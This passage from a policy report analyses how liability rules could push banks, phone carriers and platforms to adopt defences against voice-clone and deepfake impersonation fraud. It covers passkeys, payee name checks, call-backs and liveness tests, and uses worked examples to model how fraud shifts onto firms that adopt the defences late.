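Timing is another problem, because most detectors analyse recordings and a victim may have paid before one is available. *SENTRY* proposes a device inside the network that would log, challenge or cut off a suspicious call in progress. Research on detection during live calls is scarce. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) classified 389 papers on detection methods from 2017 to 2025 and found that 71 per cent dealt with video of public figures. Another 28.5 per cent covered audio, almost all of it recorded in advance, and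 none focused on warning people during a live call. None of the 13 widely used benchmarks, the shared tests for comparing detectors, covered live audio either. The search covered security conferences thinly and may have missed some work on phone calls, but that probably doesn't explain such a large imbalance.

A bank could prove that it used a synthetic-voice detector by logging the score for each call, but the score would not reliably identify impostors. A human impostor passes because the voice is real, while an honest caller who uses a synthetic voice because of a disability may fail. Without an accepted test of how well detectors work on live calls, a rule that required them would also let a firm install a poor one and escape liability.

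Recognising customers by their voice is a related but riskier practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for how American federal agencies identify people online, and many other organisations follow them. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid using voice comparison to authenticate people. They allow face and fingerprint matching only together with a physical device, partly because faces and fingerprints are not secrets.

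### Checking faces and setting challenges

A bank that opens accounts online often compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Liveness checks test whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a mask or a screen. The identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires these checks to accept fewer than 7 per cent of impostor attempts, in tests that follow the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023. Independent laboratories have to test the systems periodically.

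A seven per cent limit is loose when a criminal can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a seven per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give the criminal about an even chance of getting through at least once. A bank therefore needs to limit attempts and look for connections between applications.

The test also covers only attacks in which the criminal holds a fake up to a camera. In an injection attack, the criminal bypasses the camera and feeds forged video into the software. The face match does not prevent this, and NIST warns that even liveness checks are "not sufficient to address all possible cases". NIST requires firms to look for signs such as a virtual camera or a tampered phone, test their forgery detection against available fakes, and tell the organisations that rely on them, on request, what share they miss, but it sets no maximum for that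 share. CEN, a European standards body, published a specification for testing defences against injection (CEN/TS 18099) in 2024, so a rule could cite a test for each type of attack.

When staff check someone's identity over video, NIST also requires unpredictable requests, such as moving an object between the camera and the face. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to phone calls. The system asks the caller to do a task that is easy for a person but difficult for a voice-cloning program, then looks for distortion in the reply. It also checks that the caller did the task and that the voice stayed the same, so that a criminal cannot briefly switch off the clone to do it. Detection was 91 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the task, compared with 71 per cent without one.

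Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Yasur and colleagues collected five real-time cloning tools and tested their defence on the best two, choosing tasks that the tools of the time performed badly. Voice synthesis has improved a great deal since, so a rule that listed particular challenges could be out of date before firms had finished installing them.

### Passkeys and approval in the bank's app

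A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The customer's device keeps one key secret and gives the bank the other. To log in:

1. The bank sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
3. The device signs the number with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature.

A customer's device uses a passkey only at the bank's genuine web address. A fake site therefore gets nothing it can use, and the customer cannot read the key aloud to a caller. NIST calls this phishing resistance, which it defines as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". One-time codes do not qualify, because a criminal who obtains one can enter it at the real bank.

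NIST defines three levels of assurance. Services at the middle level must offer a phishing-resistant option, and at the highest level customers have to use one. Passkeys that sync between a customer's devices through a cloud account are acceptable at the middle level but not at the highest, where the key must never leave its hardware. Codes sent by text or phone call are the only method NIST classes as restricted. An organisation that uses them has to offer an alternative, warn people of the risks and plan for when it can no longer accept them.

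Passkeys are the closest equivalent to the chip. They have open standards (FIDO2 and WebAuthn) and an industry certification scheme, and the bank's log records which key signed and when. They are vulnerable when a customer replaces a lost phone, because a criminal with a convincing imitation of the customer's voice can target the staff who register the new one. A rule that named passkeys would therefore have to cover replacement too, for example with a delay like Singapore's 12-hour wait after a customer activates a new security token.

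However, a passkey identifies the customer to the bank and doesn't verify who is on the phone. The mother in Ohio would unlock hers and send $9,000 to the criminal. Approval in the bank's app has the same limit. The app can show the amount and the recipient before she approves, which exposes a criminal who lied about either, but she already knows both and believes the story behind them.

### Proving that the bank is calling

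To stop criminals who pose as the bank, the bank has to identify itself to the customer. Some banks do this in their apps. In 2023, the British bank Monzo added a screen that shows whether its staff are on a call with the customer. A cloned voice doesn't affect this check, because the bank confirms the call through an app the customer has already logged into.

A bank's records can show whether its app offered a screen telling customers if the bank was calling them, and whether the bank was in fact calling. The main weakness of this method is that a frightened customer may not look. The app could reduce this problem by showing the screen automatically whenever someone starts a payment during a phone call. No common standard sets out what the screen should show, so a rule would have to describe what it must do.

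*CallShield* (2026) describes a research prototype that would carry out the check through the call's audio. The caller and the person called share a secret key in advance. During the call, the system hides a fresh random number in the audio, and the caller's side returns a code calculated from that number and the key. A criminal with a perfect copy of the voice cannot produce the code without the key, and a recording of an earlier call fails because the number has changed. This would suit banks and their customers, who could share a key through their existing relationship. The system is still a prototype, so there are no certified products that a rule could require.

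### What a verified phone number proves

Criminals often make a false number appear on the victim's screen. To prevent this, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already requires phone companies to use a form of caller authentication called STIR/SHAKEN, as its *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains. The company that puts the call onto the network adds a digital signature containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may show a tick.

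- Grade A means that the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
- Grade B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed the right to the number.
- Grade C means that the call came from elsewhere, such as abroad, and the company has no relationship with the caller.

Even grade A shows only that the number is genuine. The FCC acknowledged that, for people receiving calls, the system "often does not let them know who is calling". A criminal who rents a number legitimately can get grade A and then imitate any voice. In 2025 the FCC proposed that phone companies send a verified name with any call they mark as grade A. That would help against criminals who pose as banks or public bodies, if the companies checked the names properly.

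Coverage is also incomplete because the system works only on internet protocol networks, and parts of the American phone network still use older equipment. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8 per cent of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share it had recorded, and 33.8 per cent had grade A. These figures come from phone companies that buy its software, so they may not match the whole market. TNS (2026), which also sells services to phone companies, found signatures on about 85 per cent of calls between the seven largest carriers, compared with about 20 per cent for other carriers.

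The grades carry some information. In August 2026, automated calls (robocalls) made up 1.6 per cent of grade A calls and 7.8 per cent of grade C calls. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave grade A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. Each company grades its own customers, and one firm told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of calls, not from whether the calls are legitimate. 3-D Secure had a similar problem in its early years, when each issuer decided how hard to check the buyer.

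Phone companies have been deploying the system for roughly five years (Trusty, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, 2026), and regulators want to tighten it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposed stricter conditions for each grade, closer checks on the companies from which a carrier accepts calls, and a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-protocol networks. It cited one company's analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls, although more than 10,800 providers have registered with the FCC.

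A signature could still be useful evidence, since it names the phone company that vouched for the call. A rule could make a company pay if it gave grade A to a caller it had not checked. A phone company should not escape liability merely because it signed the call.

### Checking the name on the account

In a payee name check, the payer enters the recipient's name and account details, and the sending provider asks the receiving provider whether they match. In Britain, where this service is called Confirmation of Payee, the payer learns before sending whether the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. The service covers about 99 per cent of Faster Payments.

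Synthetic voices do not affect the check because no person judges anything by ear or eye. The messages between the two providers leave a record, and shared technical rules let each firm's system respond to the others. The European version already makes a bank liable if it skips the check. Of the methods that verify the payment rather than the person, this one is the easiest to put in a rule.

The name check would help the clerk if the criminals claimed to be an existing supplier but gave an account in another name, but it would do little if they introduced a new supplier under the account's real name. Legitimate payments can also fail to match when a business trades under a different name, and customers who see many false warnings may start to ignore them. British victims still lost large sums to authorised fraud in 2025, when the check already covered almost all domestic transfers.

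### Calling back with a second approver

In a call-back, the recipient of a request asks the supposed sender to confirm it through a channel that the criminal did not choose. For example, a clerk who receives a request from the chief executive on a video call would ring the number in the company's own directory, because an impersonator could not answer that call. The number must come from records that predate the request, since criminals also supply contact details.

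A criminal who takes control of the executive's phone number could answer the call-back, and NIST restricts codes sent over the phone network because of doubts about the network's security. A company can reduce the risk by asking for confirmation in an internal app protected by a passkey. It can also require a second approver who took no part in the original meeting.

The procedure takes little staff time at a company that makes few large payments. If the clerk's employer sends 20 payments a month large enough to need a call-back, and each call-back takes two people ten minutes, the total is less than seven hours a month to guard against losses such as the $250,000 wire.

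The company's log should record the details of each call-back and where the phone number came from. Call-backs have no certificate like the one for chip terminals, but an auditor can compare the log with the payments. A rule would have to define the procedure precisely, or a company could claim to have complied by calling a number printed on the fraudulent invoice.

### Which impersonations can a rule on firms reach?

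A liability rule can push a firm to install a protection only if the firm can use it. The table shows who can use protections against the main kinds of impersonation.

| The criminal poses as | Who could check | Most useful method | How far a rule reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer logging in | The customer's bank | Passkey | Most cases, if it covers lost devices |
| A new customer | The bank or lender | Liveness check with injection tests | Some cases |
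| The victim's bank | The real bank | In-app call confirmation | Most cases where the victim looks |
| An executive or supplier | The company and its bank | Call-back with a second approver, payee name check | Most cases where the company follows the procedure |
| A public body | Phone companies and the payer's bank | Verified caller name, payee name check | Some cases |
| A relative | Nobody on the call, only the payer's bank | Delay and a prompt to call back | Few cases |

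These methods leave the clearest gap in calls between relatives. When the mother hears her son's voice, no bank, employer or agency can prove who the caller is. Her phone company could confirm that the number was genuine, but the criminal might say he had borrowed a phone. Her passkey would work as designed and the payee's name could match the account, so those checks might not stop the payment.

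Families can protect themselves by calling the relative back, or by agreeing on a private question that only the real relative could answer. A law cannot sensibly make a son liable for failing to set up such a question with his mother. If someone impersonating him asks her for money, her bank can act only when she makes the payment, by holding it and asking her to call her son. The bank's records would show that it did this, but not whether she called.

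A bank could go further by letting customers nominate a second person, such as another of the mother's children, to approve large payments to new recipients. This would apply the company procedure to families. Customers would have to plan ahead and be willing to share some control of their accounts, so it would probably protect only a minority.

The documented gap is small in money terms. Americans reported a little over $5 million in AI-related losses to distress calls in 2025, whereas British victims alone lost about £139 million to criminals posing as banks, police, other organisations, executives and suppliers, with or without AI. Families probably under-report, and a victim can lose her savings even if the national total is small. But a rule on firms could reach the kinds of impersonation that cause most of the recorded losses.

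### Which methods are ready?

The table applies the four tests to each method.

| Method | What it proves | Can a synthetic voice or face defeat it? | Record of use | Standard or certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | The customer's device approved a login or payment | No, unless it fools staff who replace a lost device | Yes | Both |
| In-app call confirmation | Whether the bank is calling | No | Yes | Neither |
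| Call-back with a second approver | A person reached on a known number agrees | Not directly | Yes, if the firm logs it | No common standard, but open to audit |
| Caller-number authentication | The caller may use the number | It does not examine the voice | Yes | Standard, but unreliable grading |
| Payee name check | The name matches the account | No | Yes | Shared technical rules |
| Voice detector | The voice is probably synthetic or real | Yes | Possible | No accepted test for live calls |
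| Liveness check | A live face is probably present | Sometimes, especially by injection | Yes | Both, but injection tests are newer |
| Challenge on a call | The caller can do a task that cloning tools find hard | Increasingly likely | Possible | Neither |

A liability rule could already require passkeys and payee name checks. Each verifies a specific fact and leaves a record that a bank, a customer and a court can inspect. Together they would protect against stolen logins and some misdirected payments, but they would not stop a deceived customer from paying a money mule under the mule's own name.

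A liability rule could require call-backs with a second approver for company payments, if it specifies where the phone number must come from, how independent the approver must be and what the log must contain. This method offers the best protection in cases like Arup's. Banks could already offer in-app call confirmation, but regulators would first need to set a minimum standard so that banks could not satisfy the rule with a screen hidden in a menu.

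A liability rule should require liveness checks to pass a specified test, rather than name a product. The test should cover both camera and injection attacks, and it should be recent, because a pass from two years ago is little evidence that a check can detect today's forgeries. The rule should not require caller-number authentication until its grades are more trustworthy.

Voice detectors and call challenges are not ready to be required. Firms can still use them to decide which calls to check with a call-back, since a false alarm would then delay a customer by a few minutes instead of turning them away. Lawmakers should be careful about how they treat a detector's warnings. If a bank were liable for every warning it overlooked, and a bank without a detector faced no such risk, the safest course would be not to install one. American law already gives receiving banks a similar reason not to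 check whether the name on a payment matches the account.

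## How could a liability shift avoid pushing fraud onto late adopters and their customers?

Suppose two banks, A and B, each face 1,000 impersonation attempts a year. Twenty per cent succeed, and each success costs £2,000, so losses total £400,000 a year at each bank. Bank A then adopts a check that cuts the success rate to 5 per cent, and criminals move 500 of their attempts from A to B.

| | Attempts | Successful frauds | Yearly loss |
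|---|---|---|---|
| Either bank, before anyone adopts | 1,000 | 200 | £400,000 |
| Bank A, after only A adopts | 500 | 25 | £50,000 |
| Bank B, after only A adopts | 1,500 | 300 | £600,000 |
| Either bank, after both adopt | 1,000 | 50 | £100,000 |

A's check cuts total losses from £800,000 to £650,000, but B's losses rise by half although B has done nothing differently. If B's customers bear those losses, A's check costs them £200,000 a year, and B has no financial reason to respond.

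A liability shift that makes B pay the £600,000 would give it a reason to adopt the check. The check costs £150,000 a year and would cut the loss on B's 1,500 attempts by £450,000, to £150,000. Before A adopted the check, it would have cut B's loss by only £300,000. The fraud displaced from A therefore gives B a stronger reason to adopt, as long as B bears the loss and can afford the check.

A small payment firm, C, faces only 100 attempts a year. The check would save it £300 per attempt, or £30,000 a year, so C does better to go without it and bear its £40,000 of losses. The check covers its cost only for firms that face at least 500 attempts a year. If displaced criminals raised C's attempts to 500, C would have a reason to adopt the check, but it would already be losing £200,000 a year. A shared service that gave C the same protection for £20,000 a year would pay for itself at 67 attempts.

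### Splitting the loss

Britain splits each refund equally between the sending and receiving providers. With an equal split, C would save only £15,000 by joining the shared service, which is less than the £20,000 fee, so it would stay out even though the service would prevent £30,000 of fraud. Bank B would still adopt the check, because half of £450,000 is more than £150,000. Real firms also receive stolen money, so a split gives them a reason to watch incoming payments, as it seems to have done in Britain.

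The receiving providers would save the other £15,000 if C joined the service. They would gain by giving C a discount of just over £5,000, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. A levy on all payment firms could fund the discount.

The rule could instead split a loss only when both providers made their required checks, and charge the whole loss to a provider that skipped its own. If the receiving providers made theirs, C would pay £40,000 without the service and £5,000 with it, and the £35,000 saving would be enough to make it join. Each firm would also keep paying half the cost of any fraud that got past the checks. But this version is harsh on a firm that wants to comply and cannot yet, like the American shops that had to wait for their chip terminals to be certified.

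### Refunding the customer whoever pays

A rule can settle the customer's refund separately from which firm bears the cost. British victims get their money back from their own provider, so the sending and receiving firms can argue over their shares without delaying the refund. Under Singapore's framework, by contrast, the victim bears the loss if every firm met its duties. In the example, that rule would leave Bank A's customers to bear the £50,000 loss from fraud that got past A's check.

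A right to a refund does not guarantee that every firm will treat customers equally. At most British firms, complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, amounted to 1 or 2 per cent of claims. Frontier Economics found that at four firms outside the old voluntary code the figure was between 4 and 13 per cent.

Another gap is the cap on refunds, which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator lowered to £85,000 partly because larger claims might bankrupt small firms. Some industry respondents pointed out that a single fraud could exceed the minimum capital of some electronic money firms. In *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024), the regulator acknowledged that nobody had supplied new evidence to quantify this risk, and described the cut as precautionary. Of 147 respondents, 120 wanted to keep the higher cap. Most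 of them were individual consumers, while organisations were evenly split.

A victim who loses more than the cap can complain to the ombudsman about the rest, but respondents expected most of these complaints to be against the sending provider. Some argued that receiving providers would then have less reason to close money mules' accounts. Firms that had followed the voluntary code refunded an average of 37 per cent of the money lost above the cap, though some refunded nearly all of it and others none.

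The cap protects the firm by leaving the victim to bear any loss above it. A rule could limit what a small firm pays and still refund the victim in full if a common fund covered the difference.

### Giving small firms time

Suppose A and B both adopt the check and a tenth of the 2,000 fraud attempts against them move to C. C's attempts triple to 300, and its losses rise from £40,000 to £120,000 a year. A later deadline for small firms would give C more time to install the check, but criminals would also learn from it which firms were still unprotected.

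Some newer banks asked for a phased start, but the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) rejected it because refunds need co-ordination across the whole payment system. If C were exempt, a bank whose customer had sent money to an account at C could not collect C's half of the refund. This is a good argument for starting every customer's right to a refund on the same day. But a rule can still phase in small firms' share of the cost without delaying or reducing victims' refunds.

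For example, a transitional rule could limit C's refund costs to £40,000 a year, with a common fund paying the other £80,000. A and B could afford to fill the fund, which would cover fraud that their own checks had pushed towards C. Each would lose £90,000 a year to fraud and spend £150,000 on the check and £40,000 on the fund, leaving it £120,000 a year better off than before anyone adopted.

An unconditional limit, however, would remove C's reason to join the shared service. C would pay £50,000 if it joined (£20,000 in fees and £30,000 in losses), but £40,000 if it stayed out and relied on the limit. The limit should therefore apply only to firms that have joined or are waiting to join, and should have an end date. Visa's 2016 limits on chargebacks had an end date but applied whether or not a shop had ordered a chip terminal.

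The regulator also rejected a cap that varied with a firm's size and risk, because it would weaken some firms' incentives and make refunds inconsistent. A common fund would give victims the same refund wherever they banked. Tying the limit to the shared service would preserve most of the incentive.

The start date should depend on whether firms can get the protection. A regulator could publish waiting times for certification and start the shift once, say, nine in ten applicants received a decision within eight weeks. It should not wait for a given share of firms to adopt, because firms could then postpone the rule by doing nothing. Certifiers that caused long delays could pay into the fund, which would give them a reason to work faster that American payment processors lacked during the chip-card shift.

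The larger firms through which many small British firms connect to Faster Payments could also run the shared service, supplying the check along with the connection. They should not take on the liability as well. The regulator put the refund duty directly on each of more than 1,500 payment firms after respondents warned that the firms providing access might otherwise cut back their services to small ones.

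Voluntary co-operation may not be enough to build such a service. In June 2023 the regulator expected firms to begin using a shared system for fraud data by the end of that year. A pilot had shown that sharing could significantly improve detection, but the effort has since stalled.

### Covering the places fraud could go

Fraud can also move to payments outside the rule. The British regulator started with Faster Payments because criminals used them for 97 per cent of authorised fraud payments in 2021, but it foresaw several ways fraud could move elsewhere. The Bank of England adopted the same start date and cap for CHAPS, which it runs. Fewer than 200 scams used CHAPS in 2025, with losses of £17.6 million, an average of more than £88,000 each. That average is above the cap, so refunds cover less of the loss on CHAPS than on Faster Payments.

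The regulator had no power over transfers between two accounts at the same bank, because they do not cross a payment system it regulates. It could only urge banks to refund victims of fraud on these transfers in the same way. International transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges stayed outside the rule, and fraud has since grown on both routes.

A criminal can also persuade a victim to move savings from a main bank to the victim's own account at a newer payment firm, and then to the criminal. The British rule normally covers only the final payment, when the money leaves the victim's control. The newer firm therefore pays the sending provider's half of the refund and the main bank pays nothing, although the main bank may have been the first to see an unusual withdrawal. The rule could make the main bank share the cost when the money moves on within a day or two, which would reduce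 what smaller firms pay when criminals route money through them.

International transfers are harder because a national rule cannot easily make a foreign bank pay. The rule could make the sending provider bear the whole refund, doubling that provider's incentive to check payments going abroad. People who send money to relatives in other countries would probably face more delays.

Limits and exemptions in refund rules can also push fraud onto particular customers. The British regulator dropped a planned minimum claim after respondents warned that fraudsters would keep thefts below it and hurt poorer customers. It also refused to exempt vulnerable customers from the maximum refund. One reason, according to Foot Anstey's *PSR publishes APP scams Reimbursement Policy Statement*, was that criminals might then target them.

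A firm can also move resources from preventing one type of fraud to preventing another. Some firms told Frontier Economics that their work on authorised fraud had taken staff and money away from preventing other fraud, while others said it had improved their defences generally.

### Measuring displacement and adjusting the rule

A regulator will not foresee every route fraud could take, so it needs data on where fraud moves. Britain has only estimates for international and cryptocurrency fraud. A better system would record losses by date of payment, for both covered and uncovered payments, starting a year before the shift. Publishing firm-by-firm results did little to change British firms' behaviour, but the regulator needs the data to decide when to extend the rule.

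The rule could set in advance the conditions for extending it to other types of payment if fraud moved to them. For instance, if losses on an uncovered type of payment rose by half in a year, the rule would cover it six months later unless the regulator gave reasons to stop the extension. Firms would have time to prepare, and criminals could not count on the gap lasting. The regulator needs the power to stop an extension because losses may rise for other reasons. British cryptocurrency fraud, for example, was growing before the refund rule was final.

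British experience shows why firms need notice. The regulator announced the lower cap 12 days before the rule took effect, and an industry body reported that some firms had to pause or withdraw messages to customers. But the regulator dropped a plan to tie the cap automatically to the deposit insurance limit. Most respondents opposed the plan, and the regulator preferred to consult on each change using current fraud data. That objection would apply less to a trigger based on fraud losses, which, unlike the deposit limit, would track fraud.

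### Safe harbour or outcome-based liability?

A safe harbour frees a firm from liability if it met a stated standard. This suits a small firm, which can buy the specified check and know its costs. But the check may become less effective as AI improves. Suppose new cloning tools raise the success rate of attacks against Bank B's check from 5 to 15 per cent. Losses from the 1,000 attempts it faces each year would triple to £300,000. An £80,000 upgrade would cut the rate back to 5 per cent. The table shows B's yearly costs, excluding the price of the original check.

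| Rule | B keeps the old check | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour | £0 | £80,000 |
| B pays half the losses | £150,000 | £130,000 |
| Full outcome-based liability | £300,000 | £180,000 |

Under a full safe harbour, B would not buy the upgrade, although it would prevent £200,000 of fraud. B would buy it if it had to pay half or all of the losses. A partial safe harbour, which lowers a compliant firm's share of the losses without removing it, can therefore keep a firm improving its defences. But if the upgrade cost between £100,000 and £200,000, B would buy it only under full liability, not half.

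Britain's Payment Systems Regulator wrote that there was "no simple checklist approach" to preventing fraud. In a separate response to its consultation, it said it was setting minimum standards and defining the outcomes it expected (Payment Systems Regulator, 2023). This focus on outcomes lets firms change their methods as criminals change theirs.

Open-ended liability also gives firms a reason to refuse risky customers. Some smaller business banks warned that banks might offer fewer services to higher-risk businesses. Several other firms dismissed the danger because they saw no typical victim that a bank could identify and drop. The regulator thought the risk manageable. However, a bank can easily identify customers who have already claimed a refund. A rule could forbid banks from closing accounts merely because of an honest claim, though a bank could still make the account inconvenient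 to use.

How long a safe harbour lasts should depend on what the check tests. Better synthetic voices do not weaken a passkey's cryptography, so a passkey certificate could last several years. A liveness check needs retesting against current forgeries much more often. A firm whose certificate had lapsed would be fully liable again.

### Would people bend the facts to reach a fair result?

A safe harbour can make the whole cost depend on one finding, such as whether a bank made a call-back. People who decide these cases might adjust their findings to get the result they want. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 199 Americans acting as mock jurors responded to sharp thresholds in accident law.

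Each participant judged two of four cases of unintentional harm involving generative AI. In one, a fake kidnapping, a voice cloned from Mrs V's TikTok videos convinced Mr V, who did not verify the story. Participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They repeated this after learning that an AI system cannot bear legal fault. Before a third round, they learned how the law turns fault into compensation, and they saw the sums change as they entered their percentages.

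For about two-thirds of the participants, the law included one of four thresholds. In one version, victims received nothing if they were at all at fault, and in another, they received nothing if they were at least 50 per cent at fault. In the other two, the company could be liable for all the compensation owed if it was at all at fault, or if it was at least 51 per cent at fault.

Participants changed their findings enough to cross a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned of no threshold. Across all four versions, learning of a threshold raised the share of findings on the victim's side of it by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6. None of the four versions had a statistically significant effect alone. Those who crossed a threshold and explained their decision did not mention the money. One participant lowered the victim's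 share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

These results suggest that sharp thresholds distort findings less than one might fear, but the test was limited because only 7 of 44 judgments in the kidnapping case started in the range where the researchers expected the any-fault rule to sway people's findings. Jurors also have no money at stake, whereas a bank judging its own customer's claim does. British firms have applied the same caution test very differently, so the decision-maker's discretion may matter more than the threshold.

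The experiment revealed another problem for victims of cloned voices. More than a third of the participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave some of it to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments. This was partly because they raised everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgments the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase.

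Nguyen and colleagues argue that companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, which would let a victim collect full compensation from any one of them. This would help if the user had no money, but it would not restore any compensation the victim lost for being partly to blame. Nguyen and colleagues accept that joint liability could burden smaller AI companies.

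A payments rule could fix the customer's share of the loss in advance, as Britain does with its excess of up to £100, so nobody would have to decide how much of the loss was the victim's fault and how much was due to the machine. The only question left would be whether the bank made the required check, which its records can show. The victim could claim the whole refund from their own bank, even if a small receiving firm had gone bankrupt.

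### What insurers already require

Businesses without a right to a refund, like the clerk's employer, may turn to insurance, and some policies already work like a technology-based rule. Insurers often pay for fraudulent transfers only if the company used specified verification methods before sending the money (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026, *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*). The National Law Review lists examples such as calling back on a known number, having two people approve transfers above a set amount, and confirming a supplier's new bank details through an independent channel.

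Star Title, a Florida property company, wired money to a criminal posing as a mortgage lender, and its insurer refused the claim partly because nobody had tried to verify the request, according to Carlton Fields' *No Coverage Under Cybercrime Endorsement for Florida Fraudulent Wire Transfer*. Law360's *Star Title Partners of Palm Harbor, LLC v. Illinois Union Insurance Company* reports that an appeals court upheld the refusal in September 2022 because the policy did not cover impersonation of that kind of recipient. The case therefore did not settle whether an insurer can refuse a claim over a missed verification, and calling back to verify the request would not have changed what the policy covered.

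Even a company that makes every check may recover little from its insurer. DeField and colleagues report that cover for these losses is often $250,000 or less. In their example, a policy pays up to $100,000 for fraudulent transfers, but only after the company has borne the first $1 million of losses itself. That policy would pay nothing for the clerk's $250,000 wire. Companies can buy extra crime insurance.

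Some insurance policies may not cover deepfakes at all. The National Law Review notes that their definitions can exclude impersonation by voice deepfake or manipulated video. Coalition, a cyber insurer that benefits from the comparison, says some rivals are adding explicit exclusions. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Deepfakes and Coverage Drift* (2025) advises companies to make sure their policies' definitions cover audio, video and live messages as well as email.

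Insurers may also influence security before a loss. Kennedys' *Deepfake deception* predicts that they will look increasingly at how companies verify executives' identities and approve transactions. None of these lawyers and insurers measured whether such requirements had led companies to adopt call-backs, but the conditions show that a contract can specify a call-back procedure clearly enough to decide a claim.

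A technology-based rule can hurt late adopters. A small company may not learn that its policy requires a particular check until its insurer refuses to pay. A public rule could require a plain warning when the company buys the policy or opens the account. It could also let the company recover if it proved that the missing check would have made no difference.

### Careless customers and false claims

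British payment firms argued that refunds would make customers careless and attract criminals. They wanted a test for refusing claims that was easier to meet than gross negligence. The regulator replied that the firms had asserted this without quantitative evidence. At a workshop the regulator held, consumers said they did not expect the rule to change how they made payments. People's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence, but the low refusal rates since then do not contradict them.

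Customers can still share some responsibility. A £100 excess gives them a reason to take care over small payments but means little to someone about to send £20,000. For large payments, a bank could ask the customer to confirm the request through a channel already on file, and could explain that ignoring this step may affect a refund. The bank should have to prove that it gave a specific warning and that the customer understood it. Criminals often coach victims to dismiss warnings, so one click on a standard message should not count as proof.

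Britain exempts vulnerable customers because its regulator believes a financial penalty cannot encourage people to take care if they are unable to. Firms have to judge vulnerability case by case, which is one reason their results differ so widely.

False claims need a different response. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* confirm that a customer who took part in the fraud cannot get a refund. Firms have proved few such cases, although some suspect more. A dishonest customer needs an accomplice with an account to receive the money, so splitting the cost of refunds between the sending and receiving providers gives the receiving provider a reason to investigate that account. The sending provider could refund small claims at once and take longer over those with evidence of collusion. Refusing refunds generally would leave many honest victims without their money in order to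 deter a few false claims.

### Customers who cannot use the check

If a rule specifies a smartphone app as the defence, people without smartphones could lose either the protection or their account. Older and disabled customers who have smartphones may still struggle to use the app. Criminals could concentrate on these customers within a bank, much as they could on banks that adopt defences late.

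Suppose Bank B adopts the check but cannot offer it to some customers. If 300 of the 1,000 fraud attempts against B targeted those customers, 60 would succeed and cost B £120,000. The other 700 would cost £70,000, bringing B's total loss to £190,000, almost twice what it would lose if the check covered everyone.

The rule should specify what the check must establish and allow several ways to do it. A customer could use a separate security device, a call to a landline already on file, or a visit to a branch. These methods cost more per customer, so the bank should remain fully liable for customers to whom it offers no suitable check. Otherwise, it could qualify for the safe harbour by protecting only the customers who are easiest to protect.

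Full liability would also tempt firms to close those customers' accounts, so it would have to come with a duty to keep serving them. The common fund could help small firms with the cost. Some extra friction is likely in any case, though Frontier Economics saw little evidence of serious wider harm from the extra checks in the British rule's first year.

### Fraud that begins on platforms

Banks object that they pay for fraud that begins on social media or over the phone. The British regulator answered that authorised fraud succeeds only if a payment goes through, so payment firms always have a chance to stop it. That justifies giving banks a duty, but it does not explain why a platform that earned money from a fake advertisement should owe nothing. Platforms can also stop some fraud at its source. The regulator cited a voluntary agreement under which Google limited financial advertisements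 to firms authorised by Britain's financial regulator.

Making platforms refund part of each loss would weaken the banks' incentives, as an equal split does. If a platform and the two payment providers each paid a third, the small firm C would save only £10,000 by joining a service that costs £20,000. A separate charge on platforms would avoid this, and the money could go into the common fund to pay for discounts on the shared service. Banks would still pay their full share of refunds, so the charge would only partly meet their complaint.

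The charge would also depend on whether the regulator counted cases or losses. According to Payment Systems Regulator figures cited by Frontier Economics, fraud that began on online platforms made up 69 per cent of authorised fraud cases but only 30 per cent of losses. Fraud that began with telephone calls and texts made up 12 per cent of cases and 31 per cent of losses. A charge per case would fall mainly on platforms and encourage them to remove the many small purchase scams. If the charge were based on losses, phone companies would pay about as much as platforms, and both would have more reason to stop the rarer impersonation calls that take someone's savings.
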